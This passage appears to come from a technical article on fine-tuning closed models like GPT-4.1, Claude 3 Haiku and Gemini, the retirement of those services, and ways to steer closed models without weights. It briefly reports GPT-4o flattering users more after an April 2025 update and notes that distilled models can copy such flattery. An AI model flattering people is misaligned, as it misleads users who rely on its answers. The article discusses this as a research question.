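Here $W$ is one of the model's original weight matrices, and $B$ and $A$ are two much thinner matrices that training adjusts. Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, training adjusts only 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. The correction is useless without $W$, so a model tuned this way works only as long as the provider keeps the original.

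Even the settings that customers can change are partly hidden. Customers set the learning rate as a multiple of the one used in pretraining, and Microsoft recommends trying multipliers from 0.02 to 0.2. But OpenAI didn't disclose its training methods for GPT-4.1, as *OpenAI replaces GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1 family plus o3 and o4-mini* points out. A customer who picks 0.1 doesn't know the actual learning rate, so they couldn't use the same one to train an open-weight model.

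Preference tuning on OpenAI's platform adds one setting, DPO's $\beta$, which can be anything from 0 to 2. This method trains only on single-turn conversations, so customers can't use it to teach a model how to handle a long exchange.

### OpenAI's services and their end

OpenAI let a limited group of customers tune the original GPT-4, and later opened tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more widely. By June 2025 it also offered preference tuning for GPT-4.1. Users welcomed this on the company's forum, including sergeliatko (2025) in *Fine-tune the GPT-4.1 family using direct preference optimization*. OpenAI lists GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, as the models that support preference tuning.

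RL tuning began as a trial program in December 2024, according to Techzine's *Microsoft expands fine-tuning capabilities in Azure AI Foundry*. On OpenAI's own platform, it came to support only o4-mini, a small reasoning model. The customer supplied prompts and a grader that gave each answer a numerical score, and OpenAI's software ran the RL.

In OpenAI's example, a company trains o4-mini to fill in questionnaires about its security. One question is whether the company has a dedicated security team. The model has to answer "yes", "no" or "needs review" and explain why. One grader checks the answer against a key, and GPT-4o scores the explanation from 0 to 1. Each counts for half of the total score, so a correct answer with an explanation that scores 0.75 earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875.

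This was the closest of OpenAI's tuning services to RLHF. A customer could have written its labelers' preferences into the judge's instructions and trained on the result. But OpenAI recommended the method for tasks where experts agree on the ideal answer, and labelers often disagree. Another problem was that the main measure of progress was the average reward, which keeps rising during overoptimization. Customers could at least pause a job, test the latest checkpoint another way and then resume.

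OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a page that the company updates as it retires models, contains most of the dates in this table:

| Date | What OpenAI closed or is due to close |
|---|---|
| January 4, 2024 | Its first tuning service, along with every model that customers had trained through it |
| October 28, 2024 | New tuning of babbage-002 and davinci-002 |
| May 7, 2026 | Tuning for organizations that had never used it |
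| July 2, 2026 | Tuning for organizations that hadn't used a tuned model in the past 60 days |
| October 23, 2026 | GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, including tuned versions |
| January 6, 2027 | New tuning jobs for all remaining customers |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, including tuned versions |

OpenAI kept to the October date for GPT-4. Four days later, *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported that the company had switched off standard GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and o1. Batista doesn't mention o4-mini, but it was missing from OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns in November, so it almost certainly closed on schedule too. That ended RL tuning on OpenAI's platform, even for customers who can still create other jobs.

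Those customers have little reason to start new projects. A copy of GPT-4.1 that finishes training on January 6 will work for eight days, unless OpenAI agrees to sell dedicated capacity beyond the shutdown date. OpenAI announced the January shutdowns on October 14, giving customers three months' notice. It normally promises at least six months for generally available models.

Microsoft has been less restrictive than OpenAI with the same models. In February 2026, it extended GPT-4o tuning for existing customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). It had already promised in 2025 to keep running tuned models after their base models retire. In May 2026, Microsoft also made RL tuning of GPT-5 generally available to customers it approves, whereas OpenAI's own platform offered RL tuning only for o4-mini. OpenAI plans to shut down the original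 GPT-5 in its own interface on December 11, 2026, but the GPT-4o extension suggests that Microsoft doesn't always follow OpenAI's dates.

### Claude on Amazon Bedrock

Anthropic let customers fine-tune one model, Claude 3 Haiku, its smallest at the time, through Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models on Amazon's cloud platform, AWS. The preview began in July 2024, and fine-tuning became generally available on November 1, according to Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude.

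This was supervised fine-tuning only. Customers uploaded prompts, each with an ideal answer, and could not submit preference pairs or a reward.

Fine-tuning could still work very well for narrow tasks. Anthropic tuned Haiku to classify insults, threats and explicit content in online comments, which raised its accuracy from 81.5% to 99.6%. The tuned model also used 85% fewer tokens per query, perhaps because it no longer needed long instructions. Anthropic ran this test on a product it was selling, and a better prompt might have improved the untuned model's score.

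AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* says that customers can't start new tuning jobs on a model once it has legacy status. Claude 3 Haiku reached that status on March 10, 2026, in the Oregon region where AWS offered tuning, about 16 months after tuning became generally available. Customers could keep using models they had already tuned until September 10, when AWS removed Claude 3 Haiku from that region.

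No later Claude model seems to have replaced Claude 3 Haiku for fine-tuning on Bedrock. In June 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed it as the only tunable Claude model, three months after AWS stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs for it. That outdated entry may be why Sawers (2026) wrote in May, in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, that businesses could still tune Claude on Bedrock.

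Private contracts are harder to rule out, because Anthropic could train a model for one large customer without announcing it. The private arrangements AWS mentions between customers and model providers concern continued access to a retired model, not training.

### Three meanings of the claim

Whether outsiders can fine-tune GPT-4 and Claude depends on what counts as fine-tuning.

| Claim | OpenAI's models | Claude |
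|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't change the weights at all | False for years. True of the original GPT-4 since October 23, 2026, and nearly true of the rest from January 2027 | False for Claude 3 Haiku from July 2024 to March 2026. Apparently true of every Claude since |
| Outsiders can't train on their own reward | True of GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. False of o4-mini until October 2026, and of GPT-5 for customers Microsoft approved | True of every public service |
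| Outsiders can't control the algorithm | True, apart from a few settings | True, apart from a few settings |

Preference tuning falls between the first two rows. A customer who tuned GPT-4.1 on preference pairs trained it on people's choices, as RLHF does, but without a reward model or RL. The customer also had to supply all the answers in advance, so preference tuning had the same disadvantage as offline DPO. A customer willing to wait could approximate online DPO by collecting new pairs after each job and tuning again.

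Control of the algorithm matters most for RLHF research. A customer of a hosted service can't change the clip range, the KL estimate, or where the software rounds numbers unless the provider offers a setting.

Outsiders could gain more control over fine-tuning closed models on Microsoft's platform. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) describes a preview called Programmed Training, in which customers write the training loop and Microsoft runs the processors. RLHF researchers need that control over the training loop, but the preview would help them fine-tune closed models only if Microsoft extended it to those models.

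### Preference tuning for Gemini

Google still offers preference tuning, while OpenAI is closing its own service. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes a service that trains certain Gemini models on pairs of answers, with the preferred answer labeled. The service accepts only text, and each example can contain up to 131,072 tokens.

The service allows up to 10 million examples, but most customers would first reach the 1 GB limit on the training file. At 2,000 characters per example, a 1 GB file would hold about 500,000 pairs of answers, about three times as many as Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains. The size limit therefore wouldn't stop a customer from running a serious experiment.

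Google Cloud strongly recommends that customers first tune the model on the preferred answers alone, usually for one or two passes, and then continue from that checkpoint with the preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues give similar advice for DPO when the answers in a dataset came from another model.

Google Cloud says the second step aims to widen the gap in likelihood between preferred and rejected answers. As with DPO, the gap can widen while both answers become less likely. A customer can't check for this without the token probabilities of the answers in the dataset.

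Customers also choose an adapter size of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. The adapter is the small set of extra weights that training adjusts. By default, a project can run at least one tuning job at a time and needs extra quota to run more. A customer who wants to compare five random seeds may have to run the jobs one after another.

Google's service lets outsiders do more than they now can with Claude, though it gives them no reward model and no RL. A team could use it to study how its own labels change a finished Gemini model, but not, for example, to study overoptimization in PPO or whether a KL penalty prevents it.

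### Why providers restrict tuning

OpenAI explained its decision in an email to developers, which Sawers quotes. The company said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so fewer customers need tuning. OpenAI gave different reasons for retiring GPT-4 and o4-mini, namely reliability and making it easier for developers to choose a model. Anthropic says it retires models to free up capacity for new ones.

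OpenAI's explanation makes sense for customers who want a certain format or tone. If a new model follows a one-line instruction, they have little reason to prepare hundreds of examples to teach it the same behavior. The explanation is less convincing for RL tuning, which customers used to improve a model's performance on tasks that a grader could score. Better instruction following doesn't necessarily help if the model already interprets the task correctly but can't do it well.

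Some customers still wanted tuning. According to davevoutila's post, hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through tuned GPT-4o models by February 2026. Laurie Voss of Arize, quoted by Sawers, thinks the market has split, with most engineers now improving the prompts and tools around a model, while a few companies such as Cursor and Cognition train more than ever on their own processors. Arize sells products for the first group, as does Tessl, which published Sawers's article, so both have an interest in this view.

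Others suspect cost was important. The consultant Rinat Abdullin, also quoted by Sawers, argues that tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both vendors and users. In the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. Microsoft's terms suggest that hosting is a real expense. The company charges by the hour for every tuned model a customer deploys, even if nobody uses it, and deletes deployments after 15 days without use.

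Safety could also be a reason, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the customer doesn't intend it. Providers therefore have to check their customers' models as well as their own. When a customer pauses a job on Foundry, Microsoft runs safety evaluations before it releases the checkpoint. Anthropic said that its tuning technique preserved the Claude 3 family's low risk of harmful outputs, but its announcement gave no supporting figures.

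OpenAI now also trains some specialized models itself. GPT-6 Rosalind, for example, is a model for life sciences research that only approved organizations can use. This lets OpenAI control the training and who uses the model, while customers get a specialized model without training one themselves.

Finally, providers may want to prevent copying. Suppose a model gives two next tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Someone training an imitation could read those numbers from a single reply that includes token probabilities, but would need about 80 sampled replies to estimate them to within 10 percentage points. Preventing copying would be a good reason to withhold token probabilities, but a weaker reason to end hosted tuning, since customers never receive the weights. OpenAI doesn't mention safety or copying as a reason for either change in its public notices, so both explanations are guesses.

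### What closed access does to research

Results from closed models can become impossible to check. On January 4, 2024, OpenAI shut down its public InstructGPT models, including text-davinci-003, and the original GPT-3 models. Outsiders can no longer make the comparison between the two that helped establish RLHF. After January 14, 2027, they will also be unable to check the results of any paper based on a tuned GPT-4.1, even if its data and settings are public.

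Models used as graders also get shut down. In OpenAI's security example, GPT-4o supplies half of the reward, and the version used in the example shuts down on the same day. A researcher who moved the experiment to an open-weight model would still need another grader, and a policy trained against a different grader may learn different behavior.

Anthropic acknowledges on its deprecations page that researchers lose access to models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. It gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, has committed to preserving the weights long term, and hopes to make past models available again someday. Preserving the weights keeps later replication possible, but only Anthropic can decide when to restore access.

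A closed model can also change while it is still available. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026, and three days later fixed a software bug that had made them worse at understanding images. It advised affected customers to rerun their evaluations. Image tests run in those three days reflected the bug as well as the models' abilities.

Customers have few ways to diagnose a poor result from a hosted job. They can look at the loss or the average reward, try another seed and check their data, but they can't measure the mismatch between sampling and training software, look at the gradients, or test a different version of the loss. A researcher who finds that preference tuning barely changes a closed model therefore can't easily tell whether the method is weak or the provider's settings are too cautious.

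Hosted tuning also usually starts from a model that the provider has already finished training. OpenAI let customers tune two base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, but stopped accepting new jobs on them in October 2024. A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 adds another stage to training that OpenAI hasn't described, and can't go back to the model as it was before RLHF to try different labels or a larger KL penalty.

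GPT-4o flattered users more after its April 2025 update. To test whether the new reward based on user ratings helped cause this, researchers would need to repeat the RL stage without that reward, using the earlier checkpoint, the prompts, and the other reward signals and their weights. OpenAI has all of these. An outsider could only fine-tune the finished model to flatter people less, which might work but wouldn't reveal what caused the flattery.

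## Steering a closed model without changing its weights

Users who can only send text to a closed model and read its replies can still bring the replies closer to what people prefer. They can rewrite the prompt, choose among several answers, or have another model correct the answer. If none of these is enough, they can train an open-weight model instead.

### Rewriting the prompt

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (BPO), an early way to turn preference pairs into better prompts. They took about 14,000 pairs from four public datasets, including HH-RLHF, and showed ChatGPT each prompt with its preferred and rejected answers. They asked it to explain the difference and rewrite the prompt to ask for what made the preferred answer better. If labelers preferred an answer that discussed yeast, "Why does bread rise?" might become "Explain why bread rises,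 including what yeast does with the sugar in the dough."

The researchers then trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights to rewrite prompts. This rewriter takes only the user's prompt as input and passes its own version to the closed model. GPT-4 compared answers to the rewritten prompts with answers to the original ones. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

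| Model | Vicuna Eval | Self-Instruct Eval | Dolly Eval | BPO's own test set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +28.7 | +13.1 | +26.0 | +20.0 | +22.0 |
| GPT-4 | +6.3 | +2.0 | +28.0 | +4.0 | +10.1 |
| Claude 2 | +20.0 | +10.3 | +2.0 | +3.0 | +8.8 |

GPT-4's average gain comes mostly from one test set. Each set has between 80 and 252 prompts, so the margin of error is at least 10 points and many of the smaller gains could be due to chance. The rewritten prompts also tend to include requests for explanations and fuller answers, which would raise scores from a judge model biased toward long answers.

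The preference pairs seem to have helped. When GPT-3.5-turbo rewrote the prompts without them, the average gain was only 4.6 points. On two Vicuna models, rewriting prompts beat PPO training by 13.8 and 7.9 points and matched DPO. Combining it with DPO beat DPO alone by 12.8 and 11.2 points, so rewriting can further improve a model already trained on preferences. But the rewriter sometimes altered passages that users wanted summarized, and it didn't learn to improve prompts about mathematics.

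### Searching for one good prompt

More recent methods usually look for a single prompt that works for a whole task, and score it with an automatic check. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tries a prompt on a small batch of examples. A language model reads the answers, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message, and proposes a revision. GEPA keeps the revision if it does better on the same batch. It chooses the next prompt to revise from those best on at least one validation example, which stops it from endlessly refining a single idea.

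GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average over six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2. More than 40% of the total gain came from one task, answering questions that require several searches. On the open-weight Qwen3 8B, GEPA averaged 54.9 and GRPO 48.9, though GRPO did better on competition mathematics. GEPA used 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts per task, while GRPO used 24,000. GEPA can also use people's written reasons for their ratings, which contain more information than a preference label.

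Prompt search doesn't always work. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tried six search methods on eight models. Performance improved in some cases, stayed the same in others and got worse in the rest. They used each method's recommended settings, so some of the losses might disappear with tuning. Some gains in such tests may come from formatting. One model's moves were illegal or unreadable 9% of the time before any search, even though the prompt listed every legal move.

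Teams can also use RL to train the prompt writer. Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026), in *RLPE*, used GRPO to train a Qwen model with 9 billion weights. It reads ten of another model's attempts at a task, marked right or wrong, and writes one prompt for the whole task. Its reward is the other model's accuracy on those ten questions with the new prompt. These are the resulting accuracies when different models wrote the prompts for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model:

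| Prompt writer | Enigmata (puzzles) | BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning) | PlanBench (planning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen, 9 billion weights | 51.6% | 27.5% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8% | 23.0% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4% | 22.2% | 58.1% |

This method needs only the text output of the model that receives the prompts, so it also works with closed models. The team has the weights of the prompt-writing model and can choose every RL setting. In principle, the team could replace the accuracy check with a reward model trained on people's preferences, which would be close to RLHF with the closed model as part of the environment. Singhal and colleagues did not test this.

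Training against a closed model would be affordable. The researchers used 12,800 rollouts and tested each prompt on ten questions, which takes about 128,000 answers. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, twice as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At that price, 128,000 answers of 500 tokens each would cost about $1,280. The finished prompt then costs little to use, since the prompt writer doesn't have to run again for each query.

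### Choosing among several answers

A team that uses best-of-n sampling for every query only has to train the reward model that picks the answer.

Choosing the best of n answers changes the policy by a limited amount. Let $u$ be the probability that a random answer scores lower than a given answer. Selection makes that answer about $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives the KL divergence from the original model:

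$$\mathrm{KL} \;\le\; \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du \;=\; \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 16, the bound is 1.84. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has just two possible answers and they are equally likely, the true KL never exceeds 0.69, however large n is. The formula is very accurate for long answers because the same answer rarely appears twice. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error for n = 16 is less than 0.001.

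Beirami and colleagues also proved that the selected answer outscores a fresh answer from the original model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time. With n = 16, the limit is 94%, because the fresh answer has a 1 in 17 chance of being the best of all 17.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an exact formula for the largest possible gain in average score. If $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy for a KL coefficient $\beta$, the gain is

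$$\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^*)\big] \;=\; \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(r,\; \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]}\right)$$

The right-hand side requires only sampled answers and their scores, so outsiders can estimate the limit for a closed model. About 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough in the paper's experiments. At the prices above, that many samples would cost roughly $10 per prompt.

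The formula holds for any reward and any model, but it doesn't prove that best-of-n reaches the limit. Earlier work proved that some gap always remains for finite n, though Monteiro Paes and colleagues found only a small one in their experiments. The table assumes normally distributed scores and 500-token answers at Claude Opus 5.5's price, and it gives gains in standard deviations.

| n | KL bound | Gain from best-of-n | Largest possible gain at that KL | Output cost per query |
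|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | $0.04 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | $0.16 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 | $1 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 | $100 |

Going from 4 to 16 samples adds 0.74 standard deviations and costs 12 cents, while going from 100 to 10,000 adds 1.34 and costs $99. In the paper's experiments, approaching the limit at the highest KL took almost 10,000 samples, which the researchers call impractical for a deployed product.

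These gains are in the reward model's score, and some may come from overoptimization. The samples also have to differ enough for selecting among them to help. Getting that variety may be harder now that some providers no longer let customers raise the temperature.

### Correcting the finished answer

A correction model, such as Aligner (Ji et al., 2024), reads the prompt and the closed model's answer, then writes a better version. Each query needs one extra answer from this small model, which adds some delay because it can't start until the closed model has finished.

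A second model can be trained to correct a closed model's answers using preference pairs, with the rejected answer as the input and the preferred one as the target. But the two answers in a pair usually come from separate samples, so the second model may learn to replace answers instead of repairing them. Minimal human edits, like the ones Stiennon and colleagues collected for summaries, would be better examples but cost more to collect.

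A small correction model may also miss a stronger model's mistakes. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well language models detect bad citations, and used GEPA to improve the instructions for Claude Haiku 4.5. With the new instructions, Haiku wrongly flagged 22% of good citations, down from 47%, but it also caught only 75% of bad ones, down from 87%. It still did worse than frontier models with ordinary instructions.

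Reviewing is easier when the errors are narrow and easy to describe. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), a second model checks an agent's requests to run other software. GEPA lengthened this reviewer's instructions from 358 to 1,599 tokens, which raised accuracy from 91.0% to 92.5% on one part of the benchmark and from 87.6% to 90.4% on another. The customer pays for the longer instructions at every check.

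### Combining token probabilities

Access to token probabilities allows a closer imitation of RLHF. A team trains a small open-weight model on its preferences, then applies the resulting change in probabilities to the large closed model:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y_t) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{large}}(y_t)\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{small,\,trained}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{small,\,original}}(y_t)}$$

Suppose the large model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4. The small model gave each 0.5 before training and now gives them 0.2 and 0.8, so the ratios of its new probabilities to its old ones are 0.4 and 1.6. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these ratios gives 0.24 and 0.64, which normalize to 27% and 73%. The ratio plays the same role as the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in the ideal RLHF policy, except that it comes from a small model and is applied one token at a time.

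Two small models have to run alongside the closed model at every token, and all three have to divide text into tokens the same way. Unless the provider runs the calculation on its own servers, the customer also has to send a separate request for each token, so a 500-token answer takes 500 requests.

Most importantly, the provider has to reveal the token probabilities. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* that methods that intervene while a model is writing often need access to its internals, which limits their use on closed models. GPT-6 Astra returns no token probabilities, so this method can't be used with it.

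A possible substitute is to apply best-of-n to one block of text at a time, keeping the best continuation before generating the next block. Beirami and colleagues note that this generally achieves a similar trade-off with about a tenth as many samples. The method needs only text from the model, but the provider has to let customers supply the beginning of an answer.

### Learning from a closed model's answers

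Distillation trains one model on another model's outputs. The simplest version uses supervised learning to fine-tune an open-weight model on a closed model's answers. The closed model can also rank the open model's own answers.

In *CycleAlign*, Hong, Tu and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on ChatGPT's feedback and used examples to steer ChatGPT. The small model, a Llama or Alpaca with 7 billion weights, wrote several answers to a prompt. ChatGPT ranked them and wrote a better one, and the small model trained on the ranking and the new answer. Rankings on which both models agreed became examples for ChatGPT's next attempt. The researchers used only 1,000 prompts and one 40 GB processor. Alpaca's score from a reward model rose from 54.3 to 69.0, close to ChatGPT's 70.4, but an existing method that ranks answers had already reached 67.6.

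The reward model's scores also conflicted with human judgments of harmlessness. It scored the new model's answers to harmful prompts 1.8 points lower than the existing method's, but human judges preferred the new model's answers 69% of the time and the existing method's 22%.

A distilled model can copy the closed model's flaws, such as flattery, as well as its strengths. Distillation also has legal limits, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service have prohibited customers from using outputs to develop competing models. A general chatbot would clearly compete, while a tool for sorting a company's own mail probably wouldn't. A team should check the current contract before training even a reward model on a closed model's answers.

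### RLHF on open weights

With open weights, a team can control every stage of RLHF, but the largest models are expensive to train. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights. Storing them at 2 bytes each takes 2.2 terabytes, which requires 28 processors with 80 GB of memory each. Training all of them at 16 bytes per weight would require 220 such processors, not counting any other network.

Training only a small LoRA correction avoids most of this extra memory. It also removes the need for a separate reference model, because the software can switch off the correction to recover the original probabilities. Teams without enough processors can rent them or use a service like Microsoft's Programmed Training preview. The service provider controls the numerical software, so customers may be unable to fix a mismatch between training and inference. This mismatch tends to be worse in mixture-of-experts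 models like Ergo.

How much capability a team gives up by switching to open weights depends on the measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long after a publicly available closed model each open model reached the same score on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

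The research group Epoch AI separately estimated in *Open-weight models* that the average gap was about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. It described the second gap as about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2026, it estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. A team that can only afford to train a small model will be further behind. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

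For research on RLHF itself, control over every stage of training is worth using an open model that is a few months behind the best closed ones. If a product depends on the strongest available model, a better prompt or best-of-4 sampling is probably worth trying first.

### What lasts and what carries over

| Route | What the team trains | Extra cost at each query |
|---|---|---|
| Trained prompt rewriter | The rewriter | One run of a small model and a longer prompt |
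| Search for one prompt | Nothing, or a prompt writer | A longer prompt |
| Best-of-16 | A reward model | 15 more answers and 16 scores |
| Correction model | The correction model | One more answer, from a small model |
| Combined token probabilities | A small policy | Two small models at every token, and possibly a request per token |
| RLHF on open weights | The policy itself | None |

Only RLHF on open weights stores the new behavior in the model that answers. With the other methods, the team keeps its prompt or small model when the provider retires the closed model, but has to check whether it works with the replacement. Prompts can transfer well. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts optimized for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimized for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. A reward model may transfer less well, because the new model's answers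 can differ from those the reward model was trained on.

Errors in preference pairs affect every method that learns from them, though not always in the same way. Random label flips shrink the gaps between scores, which weakens the signal in RL. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the flips don't affect it unless they change that order. A flipped label is more harmful in BPO, because ChatGPT must then explain why the worse answer is better and write a prompt meant to elicit that answer's features.

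Best-of-n does not protect against biases that labelers share. Suppose length is unrelated to quality, but the reward model adds half a point for each standard deviation of length and one point for each standard deviation of quality. The highest-scoring of 16 answers will then be about 0.8 standard deviations longer than average. A prompt rewriter trained on the same labels might learn to ask for more detail, but developers could find and correct this bias more easily by reading the rewritten prompts and deleting the request.
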